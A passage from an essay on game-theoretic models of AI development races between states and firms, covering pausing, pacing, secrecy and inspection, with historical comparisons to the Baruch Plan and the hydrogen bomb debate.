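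Subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses, requires one state to be ahead of the other. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy, and the harm from losing control is 2. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. That gain is large enough for the laggard to accept the danger, while the leader still prefers to pause. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, all of it from the laggard.

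A leader in this position gains little by warning its rival about the danger unless it can persuade the rival that the cost is above about 3.6. Leaving the loser with a larger share of the prize works sooner. If the loser kept half, the laggard in this example would pause as well. Like Stafford and Trager's bargain over knowledge, this arrangement is weak if the winner can break its promise.

Roussel and colleagues describe their fourth variable as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins. More uncertainty makes the outcome depend more on chance, so a state gains less by cutting corners and loses less by pausing. A technology that might never work would be a different case, because both states could run the risks of a race and get nothing. Doubt about a rival's progress is a third kind of uncertainty, which other models represent as private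 or public information.

They argue from expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes that leaders now see a loss of control as more costly than they did in 2023, and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Growing concern may well have raised the cost leaders assign to losing control, but we can't tell from statements and institutes how high that cost is. Even a large increase might not be enough to stop the race. If the cost rose from 1 to 5 for evenly matched rivals, the model would move from Preemption to Trust, where the rivals could stop racing but might not.

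### Keeping pace with safety

A model in which rivals choose only once poorly describes a competition that lasts for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026), models rivals that can change speed at any time. The paper was prompted by calls from leaders of American AI companies to slow development so that safety research could catch up.

Two firms each choose a speed between a complete pause and full racing. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any time, and the risk grows the further the firm is above the threshold. A firm that stops above the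 threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

The restrained strategy is called pacing. Firms that are tied at the threshold advance together, as fast as safety improves. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is ahead, it may race a little further but then stops and waits, while the other develops at full speed until it catches up.

Whether pacing lasts depends on the danger of racing. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

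1. When the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level on the threshold cannot sustain pacing.
2. Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing can both last.
3. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last, but a plan to race in every situation cannot, because a firm that found itself ahead would do better to slow down for a while.

A firm that races instead of pacing gains capability faster by 1 − *g*. If both race, each one's progress partly cancels the other's, so profits grow faster by only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). When the danger is smaller than this gain, both firms are better off racing, so they face no dilemma. The public might disagree, since the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. In the middle region, both firms would prefer that both pace, but each still races if it expects the other to.

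When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and firms that choose safety move at half their top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If they can move at nine-tenths of top speed, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough for restraint. Fiercer rivalry (a higher *β*) lowers the first boundary but not the second, which widens the region where the firms have to trust each other.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the leading firm is far above the safety threshold, pausing would mean a long wait in danger while giving up growth, so it prefers to keep racing. In this model, a warning that arrives after both rivals are well past the safe level may produce no restraint. The worked example has no such limit on timing, because a pause there is always safe.

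### How soon a rival notices

AI companies often have more capable systems than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its new system.

The delay lets a firm race in secret while its rival keeps to the safe pace, and by the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot close. In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the values used above (a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger), the longest delay that allows pacing under their formula is about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. In the low region, no delay is short enough. Above the upper boundary, firms can keep pacing however long the delay is.

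Joint racing also remains possible at every delay, even when the danger is high. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that slows down alone does not make the world safer, as in the version of the worked example where a second racer adds nothing. This result uses a weaker test of stability, which does not check whether a firm would still race if it unexpectedly found itself ahead.

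Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, given access to a firm's internal work, could shorten the delay. Governments would find this harder to accept than companies would, since evaluators inside a national project might learn military secrets. But a state can also use spies and satellites, which a law-abiding company cannot.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop racing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, racing forever becomes self-enforcing and is certain to end in disaster. Until the news arrives, the rival keeps advancing while the firm that stopped does not, and the danger continues.

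In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that the other might never stop under any circumstances. If this suspicion is strong enough, both race to disaster. If it is moderate, they might either stop at once or race forever. With moderate suspicion, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough. A partial inspection system could therefore encourage two states to wait for each other to stop, although no one has shown that real inspections detect violations at speeds in this range.

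### Whether there are two players

Fudenberg and Koh write about firms, and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, a firm that falls behind earns less but carries on, whereas a state that falls behind may fear conquest. On the other hand, the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting harm to the rest of society would make pacing easier, and most governments presumably care at least somewhat about their own citizens' lives.

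A larger number of competitors usually makes restraint harder. In the worked example, suppose there are four equal states and a lone racer still wins nine times in ten. A state that pauses with the others can now expect only a quarter of the prize, so pausing becomes stable only when *C* reaches 3.4, instead of 1.77. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

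States also contain companies and leaders with their own incentives. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two simultaneous AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A government that wanted to pause would have to stop its own companies, each of which might be racing against another domestic company rather than a foreign power. Roussel and colleagues add that American presidents face an election every four years. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience favours racing, so a leader who expects to be out of office before the danger arrives may race when a more patient one would not.

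### A danger that nobody has measured

All of these models assume that the players know the odds of disaster. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers' opinions about a system nobody has built. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this bad. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that both firms can see where the safety threshold is, and that nothing they do changes how fast it moves. Nobody can currently identify such a threshold for AI, and states could make it move faster by funding safety research.

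The results depend heavily on how much danger each racer adds. In the worked example, if each adds 5% instead of 15%, mutual pausing is stable only when *C* is above 7.1. If each adds 30%, mutual racing stops being stable when *C* reaches 0.83.

Rivals who disagree about the danger may therefore be playing different games. Suppose *C* is 2 for both, but A believes each racer adds a 30% danger and B believes each adds 5%. A will pause and B will race, whatever the other does. The result looks like Subversion, although neither state is ahead. Promises and inspections would not help much, because B would be acting openly on its honest opinion. Joint research into the danger might help more, if both governments were willing to believe the results.

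### Comparing ruin with defeat

The models also have to measure defeat and catastrophe on the same scale. Fudenberg and Koh treat disaster as the end of future profits, which makes the loss large but finite. Tan puts a monetary value on global ruin. An infinite loss would cause the same problem here as in Oxnevad's case for arming, except that in the original worked example a government would have to pause at any danger above zero.

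In the original example, *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing the race. If a government thinks domination by a rival would be as bad as the catastrophe, *C* is zero, even if it considers both unbearable. It will then race despite a 15% danger of catastrophe. Even if it were certain that its rival would pause, it would pause too only if racing carried a danger of at least 44%.

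A ruler can hold that position more easily than a population can. A dictator who expects a victorious rival to overthrow and kill him may see no difference between defeat and extinction. Most of his citizens would probably survive defeat, and for them *C* could be very large.

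## Whether not knowing makes rivals more careful

In the last section's models, each state can mostly see how far ahead or behind it is. Real governments often have to guess, and intuitively this could make them either more or less careful.

In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental agreements, argued that a "veil of uncertainty" can make it easier for states to cooperate, borrowing the phrase from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. States that can't tell how a rule will affect them have a reason to want one that is fair to everybody, since any of them might end up on the losing side. Suppose two states discuss an alien signal before anyone has decoded any of it, and each thinks it has an even chance of decoding it first. A rule that the winner must share half the benefits guarantees each state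 half, which a cautious government would prefer to an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Once one state has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 90% of the benefits on average without the rule, so it has little reason to sign.

Not knowing who will win makes an agreement to share easier to sign, but the winner could still refuse to share, as under Tan's proposal. The argument therefore works best for rules that states will apply many times, with different winners, and worst for a single decisive prize. It also requires both sides to be unsure who will win, and a government with far more computing power than its rival already suspects that it will decode the signal first.

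A pessimist would expect a government that can't see what its rival is doing to assume the worst. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes a remark by Einstein, printed in Newsweek in 1947, that he would have done nothing to help build an American atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Giving up safety to get ahead

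Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from a former research institute at Oxford, tried to work out which intuition is right. Their model of a race to build the first powerful AI has four rules:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
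3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than recklessness, because a team that drops all its precautions still gains only one point.

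The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, worked out from their formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing about its own position can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result, so it would be risking a disaster for a small and uncertain gain.

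A team that knows only its own capability skips precautions if it is weak. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so the danger in this case comes from races between two weak teams.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between them. If two teams with full enmity are only 0.1 apart, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If they are a full point apart, the leader can take every precaution. As *μ* rises, the chance of a close race falls more slowly than the chance that both teams are weak, which is why publicity does more harm than secrecy in the second row.

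Publicity reduces the danger in the third row. The report's abstract says more information increases the danger, but the text qualifies this for low enmity, and the numbers support the qualification. The only result without exceptions is that teams are safest when they don't know their own capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that kind of ignorance described AI research in 2013. Teams knew what money and staff they had, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. It also describes two governments that have just received the alien signal. It probably describes today's AI companies less well, since they have years of evidence about how much adding computing power improves their systems.

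### When small leads settle the race

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager add luck. If A leads B in performance by *d*, A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. With a lead of 0.2, A wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20.

A decisive race in this sense differs from a decisive advantage, which concerns how much the winner gains. The model accounts for the size of the prize through enmity, which is high if the states are bitter rivals or if losing would badly damage a state's security.

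Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because giving up some safety then buys a larger chance of winning. Whether states should know each other's capabilities is less simple. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing them has two effects:

- States that turn out to be far apart compete less, since the weaker one sees little point in cutting corners.
- States that turn out to be close cut corners drastically, because a small sacrifice of safety might decide the result.

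In the main simulation (*μ* = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9), states are safer with public capabilities when *m* is below about 6, and safer with secrecy when it is higher. At the lower values, luck matters enough that even close rivals gain little by being reckless, and making capabilities public means weak states no longer take risks without knowing their rivals' capabilities. As before, a state that doesn't know its own capability is at least as careful as one that does.

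Secrecy may do little to reduce risk in a decisive race. With the same *μ* and enmity, if the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

The practical advice would be to share information about capabilities early, while success still depends heavily on luck, and to withhold it once the technology is nearly ready. But a government can't observe *m*, and if it wrongly believes that every small lead matters, it will cut corners needlessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous. The uncertainty in *m* resembles what Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty, which also lowers the reward for haste.

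Their historical examples support the model only loosely. They argue that the United States hurried to build long-range missiles because the Soviet Union boasted about its own without showing them, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. But the United States kept building them after it learned in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, so better information doesn't seem to have slowed the build-up.

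The atomic bomb better fits the idea that not knowing makes rivals more careful. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates converged, the Allies became secretive and spent far more. But the war was also spreading then, which could explain both changes. And early in 1939, when the technical doubt was greatest, Szilard had already asked his colleagues to stop publishing.

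### The laggard's gamble

States in these models choose their level of safety once. The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states wait for better knowledge, and each can see how much the other knows. Knowledge has three levels, and a state that reaches the highest can use the technology with no risk. Until then, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At the second level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states and is worse for each than losing.

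A laggard waits if it could tolerate losing, or if its crude version of the technology would probably fail. It gambles if it is very hostile to the leader and its crude version has a reasonable chance of working. In one set of examples, the laggard's best version carries an 11% risk of disaster, but if it caught up, it could build an equally capable version with a 1% risk. Closing the gap therefore reduces the shared danger in these examples.

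This seems to contradict the finding that close rivals are the most reckless, but the results differ mostly because these states can wait. Close rivals who must choose once can improve their chances only by taking fewer precautions, while rivals who can wait may each hope to reach the safe version first. An even race is therefore probably safer when both states expect to learn how to control the technology soon, and more dangerous when each expects the other to act at any moment.

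Stafford and his colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the risk of the most powerful version is above about 20%, there is a stable outcome in which nobody uses that version. If the risk is below about 17%, both states use it at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead a state to replace a 5% risk with a 16% one.

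These figures describe the safest stable outcome for each level of risk, so real states might do worse. The effect also stops once states are using the most powerful version anyway, which happens sooner when enmity is high. After that, any further improvement makes everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to share a safety method only once it is good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or to work on making a less powerful version attractive. They do not conclude that researchers should neglect safety.

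A government may leave a technology alone because it doesn't know how to use it safely, then start using it once it knows a little more. This caution lasts only while the government recognises the danger. A state unaware that a powerful version of the technology could cause a disaster would use it.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

The cases so far have involved no promises between states. Once rivals agree to hold back, each needs to know whether the other is doing so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which includes a delay in observing a rival, more of this knowledge usually helped.

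Arms agreements are surprisingly rare. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Their model implies that, if inspection had no other effects, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could by arming openly, and a deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race.

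A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose a state will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 70% chance of catching it, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance of catching it would expose it to attack. Then no level of inspection can support an agreement, even if both sides want one.

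Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three rivalries that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

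Between the world wars, Britain refused inspection of its land and air forces partly because it feared revealing how little it had in reserve, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain and the other naval powers could still limit battleships, because these took years to build in open yards, where spies could count them.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then decided it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The treaty that followed in 1987 allowed narrower inspections at one production site, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

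These cases show that governments worried about inspection and sometimes rejected it for that reason. They are weaker evidence that the governments would otherwise have reached an agreement. Coe and Vaynman think the Iraq war would not have happened if inspection had carried no risk for Saddam, but the United States was trying to overthrow him for much of this period, and proof that he had disarmed might not have satisfied it.

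### Weapons that look like ordinary goods

How much inspection states need depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states have managed to limit some technologies even though nearly all have both civilian and military uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more if the two uses look alike, and each inspection reveals more secrets if the technology is widespread.

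| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Agreements that avoid intrusive inspection: warships |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Agreements with close inspection: nuclear technology | Very poor prospects: cyber weapons, drones, satellites from the 1970s |

A civilian nuclear plant can produce material for bombs, so inspectors have to look inside it. States have tolerated this because a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks, ships or aircraft.

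Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". They find only one agreement on the technologies there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems and which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

A technology can move from one part of the table to another. In the early space age, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, needed no inspections. Ten years later, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. In talks about banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked the United States to include the Space Shuttle, which Americans considered civilian. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Long-range missiles moved the opposite way, becoming easier to check once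 both superpowers put them in silos while space rockets still used large, well-known launch sites.

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies, which is better than choosing a few convenient cases. But only five fall in the dead zone, and states may have other reasons for not limiting drones or cyber weapons, such as finding them useful. The satellite case is the most persuasive because the same two rivals reached an agreement early and failed to reach one later, although relations between them had also changed.

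### Watching for something nobody has seen

These arguments assume that inspectors know what they are looking for. If nobody knows which form of a technology is dangerous, both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions become harder to meet. The inspecting state needs to see more because any laboratory might hold the dangerous version, and the state being inspected doesn't know which of its secrets will matter, so it can safely show less.

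The sensor used in the 1987 missile treaty would be little help with the machine from the alien signal. It could check only whether a missile was of a certain type, which both sides already knew to look for. Neutral inspectors who report only "complying" or "not complying" would have the same difficulty. They could confirm that a state had built the machine exactly as the message described but might overlook a smaller device that used the same principle.

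States can sometimes avoid the problem by limiting an ingredient that they can recognise. Coe and Vaynman observe that a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is easier to check than a ban on turning it into weapons, because the production plants are large and few, while the final work is quick and easy to hide. For AI, the equivalent would be limiting the largest collections of advanced chips. This would work only while dangerous systems needed them, and it would also restrict harmless uses. Between the wars, no country wanted to give up its lorries, even though a ban on all motor vehicles would have made armies easier to limit.

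States give up the least by accepting a broad limit when a technology is new, because few people depend on it and few other secrets are connected to it. This is a reason to agree early, as states did with space. But the diplomats who wrote the 1967 Outer Space Treaty already knew what a nuclear weapon was. With a truly unfamiliar technology, the period when a limit is easiest to accept may end before anyone knows what it should forbid.

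### Which kind of ignorance helps

Not knowing who will win seems to help most. It makes fair rules more attractive and reckless haste less rewarding, as long as states are equally unsure and don't expect defeat to destroy them. Uncertainty about a rival's politics may also help. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

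Uncertainty about a rival's capability helps mainly when the two are close and a small lead would settle the race. At other times it can make a government fear it is behind when it isn't, or encourage a weak one to gamble. Uncertainty about whether a rival is keeping an agreement usually hurts, and it hurts more when governments don't know what the danger looks like. A government unsure about the danger may decide to wait, but its rival cannot confirm that it is waiting.

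Each close rival would therefore do best to learn whether the other is keeping its promises, but not exactly how advanced it is. This is hard to arrange, because an inspector who counts a rival's machines learns both. Doubt about who is ahead, the more helpful kind, may also disappear first. As a technology matures, each state discovers where it stands in the race, while its rival's laboratories can remain closed.

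## What states did with earlier technologies they did not understand

Governments have several times had to set policy on a technology before they knew what it could do or how soon a rival would have it. The table compares six such cases. The column on checking shows whether states could have told if a rival was keeping a promise of restraint, even where no one made such a promise.

| Technology | What was known | Who led | Was the danger shared? | Could rivals check? | What happened |
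|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Balloons were hard to steer and aim from; many people expected better aircraft | Nobody clearly | No | Yes, since bombing is visible | Five-year ban; most great powers stayed out of its successor |
| Atomic bomb, 1944–49 | It worked from July 1945; rivals' progress was in doubt | United States | Only through a future war | Only with intrusive inspection | No agreement; Soviet test in 1949 |
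| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Nobody knew whether it would work | United States | Mainly through war and fallout | Tests yes, research no | Both superpowers built it |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Rockets worked; many uses of space were untried | The superpowers, roughly level | Partly, since explosions in space damage everyone's satellites | Mostly, by tracking satellites | Treaty; no known breach |
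| Biological weapons, 1972 | Trials had shown they could spread disease over large areas; genetic engineering was about to arrive | United States, until it stopped in 1969 | Partly, since disease can spread back | Hardly | Treaty; huge secret Soviet breach |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Cloud seeding had small, doubtful effects; the rest was speculation | United States | Partly, since weather crosses borders | Poorly | Treaty; no known breach |

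### The plan to give up the atomic bomb

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin talks on controlling the technology before anyone had a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of this period written with AI in mind, says Bohr had little effect on Roosevelt except to make him suspect that Bohr might be a security risk. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and one month after the United States did.

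Serious planning began after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to prepare an American proposal. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) in March. They thought inspection alone would fail, since inspectors would have to catch governments misusing plants that they were otherwise entitled to run. They proposed the following:

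1. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb, including weapons research.
2. States could still run power stations and do peaceful research, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it unsuitable for bombs.
3. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed.
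4. The United States would hand over its information, materials and factories in stages, and would keep working on atomic energy until the authority existed.

The first point would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any national plant for making bomb material would have been a violation in itself. The third dealt with the fear of holding back alone. If the agreement failed, each of the main powers could have seized the plants on its own territory and started from a roughly equal position. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state that holds back while its rival races gets a payoff of 0, and this provision would raise that payoff.

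The plan also had weak points. Denaturing was speculative and has never worked as hoped. The consultants did not explain what would happen to existing bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect the consultants were vague on purpose, because some Americans wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the United Nations to have them.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch said he would not be a mere "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. In June 1946 he opened his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), by telling the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He kept the idea of an international authority but made several changes:

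- No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the earlier report had deliberately avoided both enforcement and the veto.
- Punishment would be swift and certain, and might include an atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable.
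- Private companies, rather than the authority, would do most of the mining and refining.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the survey a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn about Soviet uranium and then lose little by abandoning the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made a similar complaint that summer. He thought the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

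Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counter-proposal under which the Soviet Union would keep its veto. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled the details home that evening. States would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, including industrial processes, and another would work out policing and sanctions. According to a newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), each state would also pass its own laws against violations within six months.

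The two plans put the steps in opposite orders, and each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States went on making bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

*Atomic Energy Control*, a report from August 1946, recorded that Gromyko had dismissed the American emphasis on inspection as greatly exaggerated. Soviet policy then appeared to soften. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a permanent system of international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed on 9 November. But Molotov had explained that the Americans were attacking the Soviets for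 proposing no international control, and a scientific adviser had warned him in October that the Soviet position seemed to reject verification altogether. The new offer may therefore have been meant mainly to win an argument.

The commission approved the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, which received the report only afterwards.) In the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946), *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called this a historic agreement and said the veto over punishment was the only major point of difference. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into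 1948. The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly. By then the number of atomic bombs had risen from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100, and by 1959 it was above 10,000.

### Whether a deal was possible

The Baruch Plan may have failed because no agreement could have satisfied both governments. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and historians think he was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, which might have exposed targets for an American attack. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. American officials thought atomic bombs made up for a smaller army in Europe, and some also expected the monopoly to give them power in negotiations.

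The other explanation is that the Americans mishandled the attempt. Truman gave the job to Baruch, who knew little about the subject, largely to please Congress, and soon regretted it. Baruch spent months on the veto, although critics such as Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules. Time reported that delegates in New York were already calling the veto clause "unrealistic" in private. Scientists who might have improved the plan were busy with a fight in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Nobody was clearly in charge of policy, and Bush complained that he had never taken part in anything so disorganised.

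Zaidi and Dafoe accept most of this criticism but conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, so better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders who worried far more about an arms race. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

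The first explanation is stronger for 1946, though some of the evidence for it is weak. Stalin refused a plan that would have exposed his programme while preserving the American one for years, which does not show that he would have refused a balanced plan. But it is hard to say what a balanced plan would have looked like. Only one side had bombs, so any sequence of steps would have left somebody exposed. Bohr's proposal avoided part of this problem because it came before either side had a weapon. It is unknown whether Stalin would have been interested then, and his spies were already telling him about the project.

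American overconfidence probably did more damage than any diplomatic mistake. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and precision industry, and in 1948 he compared it to an oxcart and the United States to a car. Officials who expected the American monopoly to last for many years saw little reason to trade it away. Uncertainty about a rival can make a government hurry, but here it let officials believe what suited them. Because they no longer feared a race, they also had much less reason for restraint.

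While the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, it adopted as official policy a plan that would eventually have surrendered that monopoly. A strict realist would have predicted that the plan would fail, but perhaps not that it would be offered. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the offer to the shock of the bomb, the recent war and the influence of scientists. Support for the plan was shallow, however, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a further lesson drawn by Boudreaux and colleagues, that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The bargain modelled by Stafford and Trager, in which the leader shares discoveries but always stays ahead, might face the same complaint.

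### A weapon that might not work

The debate about the hydrogen bomb began before anyone knew how to build one, whereas governments debated how to control the atomic bomb after it had destroyed two cities. After the Soviet atomic test in 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted an all-out effort to build the "Super", as the hydrogen bomb was then called. The US Atomic Energy Commission, a domestic agency separate from the UN body, thought the question too large to settle by itself. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, the commissioners described a bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

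The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its outside scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), about building a hydrogen bomb. The committee met on 29 and 30 October with Oppenheimer in the chair. The proposed weapon would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The advisers explained that only exploding one could settle whether the design would work, and that it might take many tests to find a working design or show that none existed. They still gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. If the bomb worked, its explosive power would be limited only by the size that an aircraft or ship could carry, because deuterium was cheap and one could always add more.

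None of the eight members present supported an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted it to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They argued as follows:

- A bomb this large would be useful mainly for killing civilians, and the danger to humanity outweighed any military gain.
- The Soviet Union might not manage to build one within ten years, and an American programme would not deter it from trying.
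- If the Soviet Union built and used one anyway, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.
- Mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the weapon was possible.

The third argument directly opposes the realist case for racing. It holds that the hydrogen bomb would not give its first owner a decisive advantage, so the United States could safely come second. The last argument is that ignorance was worth preserving, because a successful test would show every other government that a hydrogen bomb could be built, and that knowledge might help them more than any stolen document.

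The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because the fallout and shock from a test could probably be detected from far away. American aircraft had just discovered the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust. Fermi said at a hearing in 1954 that he had thought "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (transcript in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

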